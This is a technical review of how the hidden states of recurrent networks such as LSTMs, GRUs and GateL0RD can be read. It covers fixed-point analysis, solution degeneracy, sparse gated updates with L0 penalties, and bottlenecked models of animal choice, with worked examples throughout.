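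Some evidence supports the claim that the hidden states are low-dimensional. Two weighted sums of the units account for about 88% of the variance in the hidden states, and four account for 95%. The evidence linking the states to plastic strain is weaker. Some units stayed active throughout the loading, and others responded briefly when its direction changed, at about steps 25, 50 and 75. The researchers suggest that these may be "memory" and "event" neurons. But the plots show averages over all the test runs, and accumulated plastic strain can only grow during a run, so a unit that simply measured elapsed time would look much the same.

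The plots also show the hidden state, not the cell state. A cell could accumulate plastic strain steadily while a changing output gate made its hidden value rise and fall. A probe for plastic strain, fitted to the cell states and tested on runs that change direction at other times, would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Axes that training leaves free

Even without leaks or mixed-in inputs, the velocity may have no dimension of its own. A linear recurrent network, which has no gates and no $\tanh$, shows why:

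$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t$$

Choose any invertible matrix $M$ and let the network store $g_t = M h_t$ instead. Substituting $h_t = M^{-1} g_t$ gives

$$g_t = (M A M^{-1})\, g_{t-1} + (M B)\, x_t, \qquad y_t = (C M^{-1})\, g_t$$

This is another linear recurrent network with different weights and the same output for every input. If $h$ holds the pool ball's $v_x$ and $v_y$ in separate dimensions, one choice of $M$ turns them into $v_x + v_y$ and $v_x - v_y$. Both networks have the same training loss, so minimizing it doesn't select the readable one. A penalty on squared weights doesn't help if $M$ is a rotation, because a rotation leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged.

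Gates remove most of this freedom. An LSTM multiplies each dimension by its own gate. After a rotation, each gate would have to act on a mixture of dimensions, which an LSTM can't do. In general, the only linear recodings that turn one LSTM or GRU into another with the same outputs are reorderings of the dimensions and changes of sign, neither of which makes a state harder to read.

However, training can directly produce a network that stores sums and differences, such as $a = v_x + v_y$ and $b = v_x - v_y$. A bounce off a side wall then turns $(a, b)$ into $(-b, -a)$, which an LSTM can learn about as easily as a change of sign in $v_x$. It has to open the gates of both dimensions, but ordinary training doesn't penalize open gates.

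Gates create some pressure to store facts in separate dimensions when a network has to write them at different times. Each dimension has a single update gate, so the network can't overwrite one fact in a dimension while preserving another there. Large GRUs trained to memorize sequences show this separation, while small ones use a different solution.

### GRUs that store symbols by magnitude

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained GRUs to repeat sequences. The network reads one to nine symbols drawn at random from a set of 30, then a start marker, and has to reproduce the symbols in order. When it starts to answer, its state is its only record of the sequence. Even the smallest networks, with 48 dimensions, repeated 95% of the sequences without an error.

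The researchers expected each position in the sequence to have its own directions in the state. They ran a trained network on two sequences and searched for a rotation of the state and an assignment of the rotated dimensions to positions. Swapping the dimensions for position 3 between the two runs, for example, should replace only the third symbol. When this failed for most network sizes, they looked for directions that hold pairs of neighboring symbols. The table shows how often each kind of edit produced the intended sequence, averaged over five networks of each size. The last row shows the results of an edit based on magnitude.

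| Dimensions in the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the directions for single positions | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Swap the directions for neighboring pairs | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Edit by magnitude | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The update gates explain the difference. In a network with 1,024 dimensions, the gates of different dimensions closed sharply at different positions, and each position's symbol stayed fixed in its own set of dimensions. In a network with 64 dimensions, all the gates closed gradually and together.

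Suppose the gates are at 1 for the first symbol, 0.1 for the second and 0.01 for the third, and each candidate is simply a vector $e$ that stands for the symbol. The state after each step is then

$$\begin{aligned}
h_1 &= e_1\\
h_2 &= 0.9\,e_1 + 0.1\,e_2\\
h_3 &= 0.891\,e_1 + 0.099\,e_2 + 0.01\,e_3
\end{aligned}$$

A symbol has the same direction wherever it occurs, and its size indicates its position, much as in the packed number $10v_x + v_y$. To decode the state, the network outputs the largest symbol and receives it back as its next input. It then removes that symbol from the state, which leaves the second one as the largest. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion.

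To replace the symbol at position $j$, they added the difference between two learned symbol vectors, at the size that belongs to that position:

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g\gamma^{j} + \beta j + b$$

They learned the vectors and the scaling parameters $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ from the trained network's behavior. For 64 dimensions, the edit worked 87% of the time. When they fixed both $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1, which stopped the scale from shrinking from one position to the next, the success rate fell to 21%.

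Neither a linear nor a nonlinear probe could decode such a state by reading the whole sequence at once. Only probes that removed each symbol before reading the next succeeded. Even a flexible probe can therefore fail because it reads the state in the wrong way.

The magnitude edit also works on the large networks, which have separate directions for each position, so its success alone does not show that a network stores symbols this way. Csordás and colleagues think the edit can approximate the large networks' gates closely enough by using different rates of decay in different dimensions. For the small networks, the evidence also depends on the failure of the other edits. To check that the search was not at fault, they applied it to small GRUs that did not receive their own outputs as inputs, and it did find separate directions there.

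The small networks probably use this code because they are short of space. With 30 symbols and nine positions, separate storage has to distinguish 270 combinations, which is a lot for 64 dimensions. The onion code needs only 30 directions, but it depends on reading the symbols in order. A network that tracks a ball has only a few numbers to store and needs all of them at every step, so the code would be much less useful there. Csordás and colleagues suspect that LSTMs can learn the same code, but they tested only GRUs.

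### Different solutions to the same task

A researcher who has worked out one network's state may have to start again with a second network trained on the same task. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found that networks with identical training settings arrived at qualitatively different solutions. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), several internal structures emerged for one task, though the group of units that produced one of the rhythms, theta, stayed relatively independent in most training runs.

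In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied what makes such differences larger or smaller. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks: remembering binary inputs, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, generating sine waves, and tracking position from speed and direction. For each condition, they trained 50 networks from different random starts to a similar loss, and they call the differences that remain *solution degeneracy*. Their main experiments used simple $\tanh$ networks without gates, so the results may not carry over directly to LSTMs and GRUs.

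They measured differences in three ways. For dynamics, they fitted a linear rule $A$ to the way each network's activity evolves, then looked for the rotation or reflection $C$ that brings two networks' rules closest together:

$$d(A_x, A_y) = \min_{C} \lVert A_x - C A_y C^{-1} \rVert$$

This is the same recoding as in the linear network, and here it removes differences that come only from the choice of axes. The comparison of weights allowed only a reordering of the units. The behavioral comparison doubled the length of the delay or the whole trial and measured how much the networks' errors varied.

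| Change in training | Differences in dynamics | Differences in weights | Differences in behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | smaller | larger | smaller |
| Training reshapes internal features more | smaller | larger | larger |
| Larger network | smaller | smaller | smaller |
| Penalty for sparse or low-rank weights | smaller | smaller | smaller |

For the result on larger networks, the researchers scaled the training so that large and small networks reshaped their features equally strongly. Without this correction, a larger network tends to rely more on its random initial features, and the differences in dynamics can grow.

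Networks with similar dynamics can still store different quantities in their individual dimensions. For example, two networks can score zero on the first measure even if one stores $v_x$ and $v_y$ and the other stores their sum and difference. Huang and colleagues also compared the networks' activity patterns directly and found that the four changes affected these patterns differently from the dynamics. More consistent dynamics are therefore only limited help to someone who wants to plot one dimension and recognize a variable.

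In the pulse comparison task, a network normally reports only which pulse was larger. When the researchers also required networks to report the size of the difference, the networks' dynamics became more alike, and they formed additional lines of stable states.

### Reading how the state moves

Lines of stable states belong to a different way of reading a network, in which researchers study where the whole state settles and how it moves instead of assigning meanings to its dimensions. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, call this approach common and trace it to work that David Sussillo and Omri Barak published in 2013.

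A *fixed point* is a state $h^*$ that the network maps to itself while the input stays constant, usually at zero. A researcher can start from many states that the network has visited and adjust each one to minimize the squared distance it would move in the next step. Wherever that distance reaches zero, there is a fixed point. (For an LSTM, the search has to cover the cell state and the hidden state together.) Close to a fixed point, the network behaves almost linearly:

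$$h_{t+1} - h^* \approx J\,(h_t - h^*)$$

The matrix $J$ contains the slopes of the update at $h^*$, and its eigenvalues determine how small displacements from $h^*$ change over time. With an eigenvalue of 0.99, a displacement in the corresponding direction keeps 37% of its size after 100 steps. It grows if the eigenvalue is above 1 and stays the same size if the eigenvalue is exactly 1.

The leaking dimension with candidate $\tanh(2h)$ has three fixed points. At ±0.96 the slope is about 0.992, so small errors slowly shrink. At 0 the slope is 1.01, so any small displacement grows until the state reaches one of the other two points. The dimension can therefore store one yes-or-no fact.

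This analysis doesn't depend on the choice of axes. If a network stores $g = Mh$ in place of $h$, the matrix $J$ becomes $MJM^{-1}$, which has the same eigenvalues. The number of fixed points and their stability also stay the same, so it doesn't matter whether a fact is stored in one coordinate or spread across 200.

A standard example is the 3-bit flip-flop task. The network receives occasional pulses of +1 or −1 on three input channels and must output the most recent pulse on each. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, trained $\tanh$ networks with 64 units on this task and found eight stable fixed points at the corners of a cube, one for each combination of the three bits. A pulse moves the state from one corner to another, and the state stays there until the next pulse.

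Isolated fixed points are not enough to represent a continuous quantity. In a *line attractor*, fixed points form a line, with an eigenvalue near 1 along it and smaller eigenvalues in the other directions. Torre and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues, who found line attractors in networks that classify the sentiment of text. Positive words push the state one way along the line and negative words the other, so the state's position on the line is a running total of the evidence. Torre and colleagues also cite work that found that, on many tasks, simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs have the same arrangement of fixed points.

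Fixed-point analysis suits tasks with quiet periods between inputs. A GRU that tracks the ball never has a quiet period, because the ball's position in its input changes at every step.

They can also miss the mechanism entirely, as Torre and colleagues found when they trained simple recurrent networks to imitate hidden Markov models. These models are random processes that jump between hidden states, each with its own output probabilities. The networks received random noise as input and learned to match the statistics of the outputs. Without noise, the activity always collapsed to a single fixed point, not to a separate one for each hidden state of the process, as one might expect.

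With noise, the state moved around closed loops. It lingered in slow regions, each associated with a particular output, and passed quickly between them. To find these regions, Torre and colleagues restarted the network many times from each state and counted the steps until the most likely output changed. They assigned a state to a slow region if this took more than eight steps. They also identified a small set of "kick neurons" that start the transitions, and confirmed this role with interventions. Linearizing around the single fixed point would have revealed little of this.

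Huang and colleagues (2026) showed that a trained network can lose its fixed points and still perform its task. Starting from a trained flip-flop network, they took small steps in weight directions that hardly affect the outputs, correcting any error after each step. The task loss stayed below 0.01, but the eight fixed points disappeared. Between pulses, the state instead drifted continuously within eight separate regions. Most of the drift was in directions that the output weights ignore, so the outputs remained steady. In a plot of single dimensions, the state would appear to change constantly, although the three stored bits stayed the same. A linear probe could still read the bits, since the network's own linear readout does so.

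Such networks came from a deliberate search, and ordinary training may rarely produce them. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) used a different search, training networks one after another and penalizing each for activity that a linear map could predict from the earlier networks' activity. These networks kept their memories without fixed points and encoded task variables less linearly. Some outperformed the usual solutions in difficult conditions outside the training range. In the 2026 study, however, two walks that Huang and colleagues steered away from the original solution produced networks with weaknesses. One network recovered poorly when the researchers disturbed its state, and the other gradually lost its memory during long waits.

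## Update gates that can close completely

Ordinary training doesn't penalize a network for changing its state. The flip-flop networks whose states drifted between pulses still solved their task, and so does an LSTM whose gates leak. Gumbsch and colleagues designed GateL0RD (Gated L0 Regularized Dynamics) to discourage such changes. They assume that many unobserved variables, such as whether a key is in someone's pocket, stay constant for long stretches and then change abruptly. GateL0RD's gates can therefore reach exactly zero, and its training loss includes a penalty for every state dimension that changes.

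### From input to output

At each time step, GateL0RD goes through five operations.

1. A *recommendation network* $r$ receives the input and the old state and proposes a new value for every dimension.
2. A *gating network* $g$ receives the same information and computes one number per dimension.
3. During training, the network adds Gaussian noise with variance 0.1 to each of these numbers. The result is the gate input $s$.
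4. A gate function turns $s$ into a value from 0 up to almost 1, and each dimension moves that fraction of the way from its old value to the proposal.
5. Two output networks, $p$ and $o$, receive the current input together with the new state, and GateL0RD multiplies their results.

As equations:

$$\begin{aligned}
s_t &= g(x_t, h_{t-1}) + \epsilon_t, \qquad \epsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, 0.1)\\
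\Lambda(s_t) &= \max(0,\; \tanh(s_t))\\
h_t &= h_{t-1} + \Lambda(s_t) \odot \big(r(x_t, h_{t-1}) - h_{t-1}\big)\\
\hat{y}_t &= p(x_t, h_t) \odot o(x_t, h_t)
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose a dimension holds 0.2 and the recommendation network outputs a candidate value of 0.8. If $s$ is −0.3, its tanh is negative, so the gate is exactly 0 and the dimension stays at 0.2. If $s$ is 0.5, the gate is 0.46 and the new value is 0.2 + 0.46 × 0.6, or about 0.48. A GRU's update differs only in its gate function, a sigmoid, which would be 0.43 when $s$ is −0.3 and would move the dimension to 0.46.

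In the default version, all four networks have a single layer, and GateL0RD has about as many weights as a GRU. Ordinary feed-forward networks process the input before it reaches the recurrent layer and the output after it leaves. Another small network sets the initial state from the first input or two. For the pool ball, it receives the first two positions, so it can write the starting velocity into the state before any gate opens. The loss does not penalize this, because it counts only later changes. A plot that subtracts the initial state shows when the stored velocity changes, but not what it was at the start.

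### A cost for each change

The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\hat{y}_t, y_t) + \lambda \sum_t \sum_i \Theta\big(\Lambda(s_t^i)\big)\Big]$$

where $i$ runs over the dimensions and the step function $\Theta$ is 1 for any positive number and 0 otherwise. The second part counts open gates, whatever their size. An open gate leaves its dimension unchanged only if the proposal happens to equal the old value, so this count is practically the number of changed dimensions.

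An L0 penalty counts the dimensions that change, regardless of how much they change, so it favors changing fewer of them. For example, a network could record a bounce by changing one dimension by 0.4 or two dimensions by 0.2 each. The L0 penalty is λ for the single change and 2λ for the pair. An L1 penalty, which adds up absolute changes, is 0.4λ for both. An L2 penalty, which adds up squared changes, is 0.16λ for the single change and 0.08λ for the pair, so it favors spreading the change out.

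The loss also sets a minimum size for an event worth recording. With a λ of 0.01 and ten steps left in the run, each change to the state adds a penalty of 0.01. If a bounce reverses a velocity of 0.2 and the state keeps the old value, the squared error is 0.16 at each step and 1.6 in total, far more than the penalty for one change. If the ball rolls over a rough patch and speeds up from 0.20 to 0.21, keeping the old value adds a total error of only 0.001, so the best network doesn't change its state.

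### How training closes a gate

Gradient descent adjusts weights according to the slope of the loss, but a step function has no useful slope because it is flat everywhere except at zero, where it jumps. GateL0RD therefore uses the *straight-through estimator*, which keeps the true step in the forward calculation but replaces it with a straight line of slope 1 when calculating slopes backward. Every open gate then receives a push of strength λ towards zero. By the chain rule, the push on the gate input is $\lambda(1 - \Lambda^2)$, which is 0.79λ for a gate at 0.46. Once the gate input is negative, the gate function is flat and the push stops.

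Without noise, the push would stop as soon as the gate input fell below zero, so many gates might end up only just closed. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, which is enough to open such gates frequently:

| Gate input before noise | Chance that the gate opens |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 83% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −0.1 | 38% |
| −0.3 | 17% |
| −1 | 0.08% |

Each accidental opening adds a penalty of λ to the loss and may disturb a stored value, so training keeps pushing the input of an unused gate down until it rarely opens. Gumbsch and colleagues switch the noise off for testing. An unfamiliar observation must then raise a gate input near −1 by a wide margin to open the gate. Noise also helps a gate that has closed too early. A closed gate passes no gradient, but when noise opens it and the prediction improves, the gradient can raise the gate input again.

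Some gates close even when λ is 0. In the ball experiment with λ at 0, the average gate was open at fewer than half of the time steps after 5,000 passes through the training data, and fewer than six of the eight dimensions changed during an average run. Gumbsch and colleagues attribute this to the flat part of the gate function. Gates close at random during training and stay closed if opening them would not reduce the loss. The same effect wastes units in other networks, where it is called the "dying ReLU" problem, but it is useful here if the variables really do change rarely.

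The straight-through estimator's slope of 1 is also the slope of the gate value itself, so the weight updates are the same as with an L1 penalty on the rectified gates. Training therefore pushes open gates to open less, although the penalty in the loss is the same for any open gate. To change a stored 0.2 to −0.2, the network can use a candidate value of −0.2 with the gate almost at 1, or a candidate value of −0.9 with the gate at 0.36. Both add λ to the loss, but the gradient favors the smaller gate value.

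A change plot needs no threshold when gates can reach exactly zero. In *Developing hierarchical anticipations via neural network-based event segmentation*, Gumbsch, Adam and colleagues (2022) built GateL0RD into a model of a simulated robot arm and defined an event boundary as any time step at which at least one gate opens. They then trained a second network to predict, from the current observation and state, what the robot would observe at the next boundary. While the hand is reaching for an object, for example, the next boundary should be the moment of contact. The boundaries are only the steps at which the network updated its memory, so a researcher still has to compare them with the real events.

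### Why a GRU or an LSTM needs more than the penalty

Sigmoid gates never reach zero, so the L0 penalty would count every gate in a GRU as open at every step, and no choice of weights could lower the penalty. Replacing the sigmoid with the rectified gate solves this, but a GRU whose state stays constant still gives constant outputs.

How much a frozen state limits a GRU depends on the task. Gumbsch and colleagues train their networks to predict the change in each observation rather than the next observation itself. When a ball rolls at constant speed, this change is constant, so a GRU with a frozen state could predict it. But a robot moves differently with each new action, and a GRU with a frozen state cannot pass the action on to the output.

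An LSTM's output gate reduces this problem, but a penalty on every gate above zero would push its separate forget and input gates towards 0, and a forget gate at 0 erases the cell. GateL0RD avoids this with a single update gate, as in a GRU, and keeps its output separate from its state, as in an LSTM.

It also sends the current input directly to both output networks. In the Robot Remote Control test task, an agent's actions begin to move a robot in another room once the agent has reached a computer. A single dimension of the state can record whether the agent has control. The robot's predicted movement is then the action multiplied by 0 or 1, which the product of $p$ and $o$ can compute without any further change to the state. When Gumbsch and colleagues replaced the product with a single output layer, prediction on this task became much worse.

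### Removing one part at a time

They tested three gate functions on the ball. Predictions were as accurate with the rectified gate as with a sigmoid gate, so the ability to close completely did not reduce accuracy. A step gate, which either keeps the old value or replaces it entirely, did worse with or without the L0 penalty. Without the penalty, its error increased during training.

Gumbsch and colleagues suggest that the network benefits from blending old and new values. A step gate could set the dimension in the worked example only to 0.2 or 0.8, although the recommendation network could learn to propose 0.48 directly. The training signal may also be a cause, because the rectified gate has an exact slope wherever it is open, while a step gate needs the straight-through approximation even for the prediction error. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

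To test the effect of noise, they compared gates without noise to gates with two different noise strengths, all at a λ of 0.01. The predictions were about equally accurate, and gates opened less often with more noise. This agrees with the calculation above, in which unused gates have to move further below zero. Starting from a state of zeros, instead of one computed from the first inputs, reduced accuracy for every type of network, and more for GateL0RD and the LSTM than for the GRU.

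The comparison with L1 and L2 penalties used Robot Remote Control. In the training data, the agent's actions grew steadily larger during each run, a pattern that has nothing to do with how the robot works. On new runs with the same pattern, the versions of GateL0RD with L1 or L2 penalties predicted better than the original, and the L2 version had the lowest average error of all the networks tested. When the action sizes were random throughout the run, the errors of both versions rose sharply, as did those of the GRU and the LSTM, and the original GateL0RD did better.

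Gumbsch and colleagues conclude that the L1 and L2 versions overfit to the timing of the actions, but these versions had sigmoid gates, so the experiment changed the penalty and the gate together. Since GateL0RD already receives the weight updates of an L1 penalty, its advantage over the L1 version probably comes from the gate. At a gate value of 0.01, an L1 penalty pushes down the input of a rectified gate with a strength of almost λ, but the input of a sigmoid gate with only 0.01λ, so the sigmoid gate keeps leaking. An L2 penalty on rectified gates would have been a useful test. All three versions used a λ of 0.001, but this does not make the penalties equally strong, because squaring a gate value between 0 and 1 makes it smaller.

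### Other ways to decide when to update

Several other designs can keep part of a state fixed. Most of those in the table are older designs that Gumbsch and colleagues review. Jain, Sujit and colleagues (2022) introduced Variational Sparse Gating in *Learning Robust Dynamics through Variational Sparse Gating*.

| Design | What decides an update | What can stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Clockwork RNN | A preset clock for each group of dimensions | A whole group, between ticks |
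| Phased LSTM | A rhythm that does not depend on events | Single dimensions, while their gates are closed |
| Skip RNN | One learned yes-or-no gate | The whole state or none of it |
| LSTM with binary gates | Learned yes-or-no forget and input gates | Single dimensions |
| Recurrent Independent Mechanisms | Competition between small recurrent networks for the input | The whole state of each inactive network |
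| Variational Sparse Gating | A learned probability for each dimension | Single dimensions |
| GateL0RD | A learned gate with a cost per opening | Single dimensions |

A fixed update schedule is a poor match for events at irregular times. If a group of dimensions updates only at steps 8, 16 and 24, it cannot record a bounce at step 11 until step 16. Gumbsch and colleagues tested a Clockwork RNN on Robot Remote Control, with three groups that updated every 1, 4 and 8 steps. Its error was about four times GateL0RD's on familiar data and thirty times on data with random action sizes, although it trained for longer.

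A Skip RNN can time its updates to the bounces, but each update applies to every dimension of the state. When the pool ball hits a side wall, the update that changes $v_x$ also rewrites the dimension that holds $v_y$. The network can learn to write the same $v_y$ back, but its gate does not protect the value. Recurrent Independent Mechanisms have a related limitation because the researcher fixes in advance how many of the small networks are active at each step, so the number is the same at a bounce as in the middle of the table, where nothing needs recording.

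An LSTM with binary gates can hold a single dimension fixed by setting that dimension's forget gate to 1 and input gate to 0. Selective-Activation RNNs come closer to GateL0RD because they add a binary mask for each dimension to a GRU and encourage sparse updates, but their output is still the state, as in any GRU. According to Gumbsch and colleagues, the earlier designs with binary gates were built for classification and language tasks, and nobody had applied them to prediction or control under partial observability.

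In 2015, David Krueger and Roland Memisevic penalized changes in the length of the state vector, without adding new gates. This keeps the length constant, but the individual dimensions can still change. For example, a state that goes from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6) still has length 1, although both dimensions have changed.

### Variational Sparse Gating

Jain and colleagues worked with agents that learn a model of their environment and plan inside it. Their starting point was DreamerV2, whose model contains a GRU. They turned the GRU's update gate into a random yes-or-no choice for each dimension:

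$$u_t \sim \text{Bernoulli}(\tilde{u}_t), \qquad h_t = u_t \odot \tilde{h}_t + (1 - u_t) \odot h_{t-1}$$

The network computes the probability $\tilde{u}_t$ from the old state and the input, then uses it to draw 0 or 1. If the draw is 0, the dimension keeps its old value exactly. If it is 1, the candidate replaces it entirely, as with the step gate that did poorly in GateL0RD. The agent's current image enters a second part of the model's state, so the GRU does not have to hold everything needed for the predictions.

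The penalty differs from GateL0RD's in an important way. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the gate's probability and a fixed target κ:

$$\tilde{u}\,\ln\frac{\tilde{u}}{\kappa} + (1-\tilde{u})\,\ln\frac{1-\tilde{u}}{1-\kappa}$$

Jain and colleagues set κ to 0.3 in most of their experiments with moving shapes. The penalty is then zero for a gate that opens with probability 0.3, 0.36 for one that is certain to stay closed, and 1.20 for one that is certain to open. If the ball bounces every five steps, a gate that opens exactly at the bounces has an average penalty of 0.53 per step, while one that opens at random 30% of the time has no penalty. But the random gate has only about a 3% chance of keeping a value for ten steps. The network will hold a value for long only if doing so improves its predictions enough to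 outweigh the penalty, which Jain and colleagues multiply by 0.1.

The main test was an arena in which the agent sees only its surroundings and has to push five objects into a goal area. In the smallest arena without distracting objects, the new agent found nearly every object and failed to score 1.4% of those it had found, compared with 14.7% for DreamerV2. In a larger arena, the figures were 25% and 34%. An agent may fail to score an object because it forgot where the object was, so the difference suggests better memory, but clumsy pushing would also raise the failure rate. Without the penalty, the new agent did significantly worse on five of nine robot control tasks.

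Jain and colleagues also state that their model's state "does not exhibit disentanglement", meaning that its variables are not separate. Gates that can hold single dimensions fixed are therefore not enough to make a state readable. The state also had 1,024 dimensions, and at the target rate about 307 of them would change at every step, too many to follow in a plot.

### A cost for information

GateL0RD makes it expensive to change a value and free to keep it. The disentangled recurrent network, or DisRNN, charges for keeping it. Miller, Eckstein and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs*, designed it to find simple models of how animals make choices. Their networks had only five dimensions, and each value passed through a noisy *bottleneck* at every time step:

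$$\tilde{z} \sim \mathcal{N}(mz,\, \sigma), \qquad \text{cost} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\sigma + m^2z^2 - 1 - \ln\sigma\big)$$

Here $z$ is the value, and training sets the multiplier $m$ and the noise variance $\sigma$. The penalty is again a Kullback–Leibler divergence, this time from a standard normal distribution. With $m$ at 0 and $\sigma$ at 1, the output is only noise and the penalty is zero. With $m$ at 1 and $\sigma$ at 0.01, a value of 0.5 passes through almost unchanged, and the penalty is 1.93. It applies at every step, even if the value never changes. A weight β sets how much the penalty counts relative to prediction accuracy.

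Each dimension also has its own small network that computes its updates, with a further bottleneck on each input to that network. After training, a researcher can tell from the noise levels which dimensions carry information and which inputs affect each of them. With five dimensions and two observations, there are 40 noise levels to check.

Miller and colleagues first tried this on artificial agents whose variables they knew. Each agent repeatedly chose left or right and sometimes received a reward. One kind, a Q-learner, kept a running average of the rewards for each side and updated only the average for the side it had just chosen. They trained a DisRNN to predict a Q-learner's choices over 1,000 sessions of 500 trials. Two of the DisRNN's five dimensions stayed in use, and their curves closely resembled the two averages. Each dimension changed only after a choice of its own side. The DisRNN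 learned these sparse updates because the process it imitated had them, since the loss does not penalize change.

A different agent kept one average for all rewards and a separate preference for one side over the other. The DisRNN again used two dimensions. As in the agent, one depended only on reward, and the other depended on choice, reward and the first dimension. Miller and colleagues judged the match in both tests by comparing plots, without computing a score such as the importance-matrix score.

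For real rats, there is no known answer to compare with. With a small β, DisRNNs predicted the choices of 20 rats about as well as LSTMs and slightly better than the best handmade model. But the number of variables the network used depended on β. For one rat, it used three at a β of 0.003, two at 0.01 and one at 0.03. The single variable combined a tendency to seek rewards with a tendency to repeat earlier choices. Miller and colleagues recommend fitting several copies at several values of β and treating the results as hypotheses about the animal. They also expect the method to need large datasets and to struggle with much more complex tasks.

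*Disentangling Interpretable Cognitive Variables That Support Human Generalization* extends the DisRNN to people doing a complex task with hidden structure. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) objects that such approaches often rely on architectural constraints chosen in advance, which limits the mechanisms they can discover. This objection also applies to GateL0RD, since its designers decided beforehand that changes should be rare.

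*LpWM* (2026) makes a world model sparse in another sense. Most of the numbers in its internal code are zero at any moment, but the nonzero ones can change at every step. In one test, an agent moved through zones with different force fields. A linear probe given only which numbers were nonzero identified the zone almost perfectly, while the agent's position was easier to decode from the sizes of the numbers. A change in which numbers are nonzero can therefore mark an event, such as crossing into a new zone, even though the code as a whole keeps changing.

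## What sparse updates show about velocity, control and grasping

The training loss penalizes changes to GateL0RD's state, so with a large enough λ the state will change rarely on any task. A plot of the state is informative only if the remaining changes occur when an unobserved variable changes. Gumbsch and colleagues looked at the states on three tasks: the pool ball, a robot that an agent steers from another room, and a robot arm that picks up a box. They trained 20 networks from different random starts for each setting, but most of their evidence about the states comes from plots of one or two networks.

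### The pool ball

The ball rolls for 50 time steps on a low-friction table, and in at least 15% of the runs it drops into a pocket. The network has an eight-dimensional state and receives only the ball's two coordinates. In testing, it receives two real positions and then uses its own predictions as inputs.

With λ at 0.01, two dimensions change in the example runs. They stay constant while the ball rolls and change abruptly near collisions, and the network reuses one dimension for successive changes in y-velocity. On average, about two dimensions changed per run. Gumbsch and colleagues write that this "hints at a tendency" to store the x- and y-velocity in separate dimensions.

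They are right to be cautious, because the average shows how many dimensions changed per run but not which bounce changed which dimension. A state that held $v_x + v_y$ and $v_x - v_y$ would also change two dimensions per run. If the state stores $v_x$ and $v_y$ in separate dimensions, a bounce off a side wall should change one and a bounce off an end wall the other, but the paper gives no counts by type of bounce. The average also covers balls of very different speeds, so if some slow balls never reach a wall, other runs must change more than two dimensions.

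The number of changing dimensions depends strongly on λ. The first three rows of this table describe example runs, and the last row gives an average.

| λ | Dimensions that change | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | low |
| 0.001 | 3 | lowest |
| 0.01 | 2 | low |
| 0.1 | fewer than at 0.01 | higher |

At a λ of 0.001, every collision in the example changed a different dimension, so no single dimension could be labeled "y-velocity". The loss penalizes the number of gate openings, so changing dimension 3 at one bounce and dimension 5 at the next adds 2λ, the same as changing dimension 3 twice. This made the network with a λ of 0.001 harder to interpret than the one with a λ of 0.01. It also had the best predictions, although errors differed little for λ between 0 and 0.01.

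Friction slows the ball slightly at every step, but the two dimensions can't record this if they stay constant between bounces. They therefore hold something like the velocity just after the last bounce. The network can only compensate for the slowing through its output, which may vary with the ball's current position.

Beside these plots, Gumbsch and colleagues show the state of a GRU and the cell state of an LSTM on the same run. They trained one-layer versions because the three-layer versions used to compare accuracy have three times as many dimensions. Both networks' states change more around collisions than elsewhere, but many dimensions also keep changing while the ball rolls freely. Gumbsch and colleagues conclude that these states are much harder to interpret, but they judged this by eye and did not fit probes to check it. A linear probe might recover the velocity from the GRU's eight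 dimensions just as well. The plots support the claim that GateL0RD is easier to read one dimension at a time, but they show little about how much the other networks store.

The prediction results give an indirect clue to how the networks handle velocity. When Gumbsch and colleagues trained the networks with real positions as inputs at every step, only GateL0RD with the penalty made reasonable predictions once it had to rely on its own outputs. They suggest that the other networks learn to re-estimate the velocity from each new position. The hand-built network for the one-dimensional ball, which computes $b_t = x_t - a_{t-1}$, shows how this can make errors grow. Suppose the ball is at 2 with velocity 2 and the network predicts 4.1 instead of 4. Given 4.1 as its next input, it computes a velocity of 2.1 and predicts 6.2, then 8.3. The error grows from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.3. A network that kept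 the stored velocity of 2 would predict 6.1 and 8.1, and its error would stay at 0.1.

This explanation fits the flat stretches in GateL0RD's plots. The gate function seems to account for part of the effect, because GateL0RD with λ at 0 also had a lower error than the GRU and the LSTM. The gap between the networks shrank with scheduled sampling, in which training gradually replaces the real inputs with the network's own predictions, but GateL0RD with λ at 0.001 still had the lowest average error. Gumbsch and colleagues used scheduled sampling for all their later prediction tasks.

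### Control of a robot in another room

In Robot Remote Control, the agent gains control of the robot in the other room as soon as it comes within 0.1 of a computer, in a space where coordinates run from −1 to 1. The network receives the positions of the agent and the robot and the agent's current action, but no direct indication of whether the agent has control.

With λ at 0.001, one of GateL0RD's eight dimensions changes in the first example, at about the time the agent gains control. In another example, the agent never reaches the computer and the state stays constant. This makes sense because without control, the network needs only the positions and the action. In the two training runs that Gumbsch and colleagues show for each type of network, the GRU and LSTM states also change strongly around when the agent gains control, but they keep changing at other times, including in the example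 without control.

They report a hit rate and a false-alarm rate only for this task. They ran GateL0RD on sequences with random actions and recorded the steps at which at least one gate opened. A step counted as an onset only if control began at exactly that step. Gates opened at 97.8% of the onsets and at 8.9% of all other steps.

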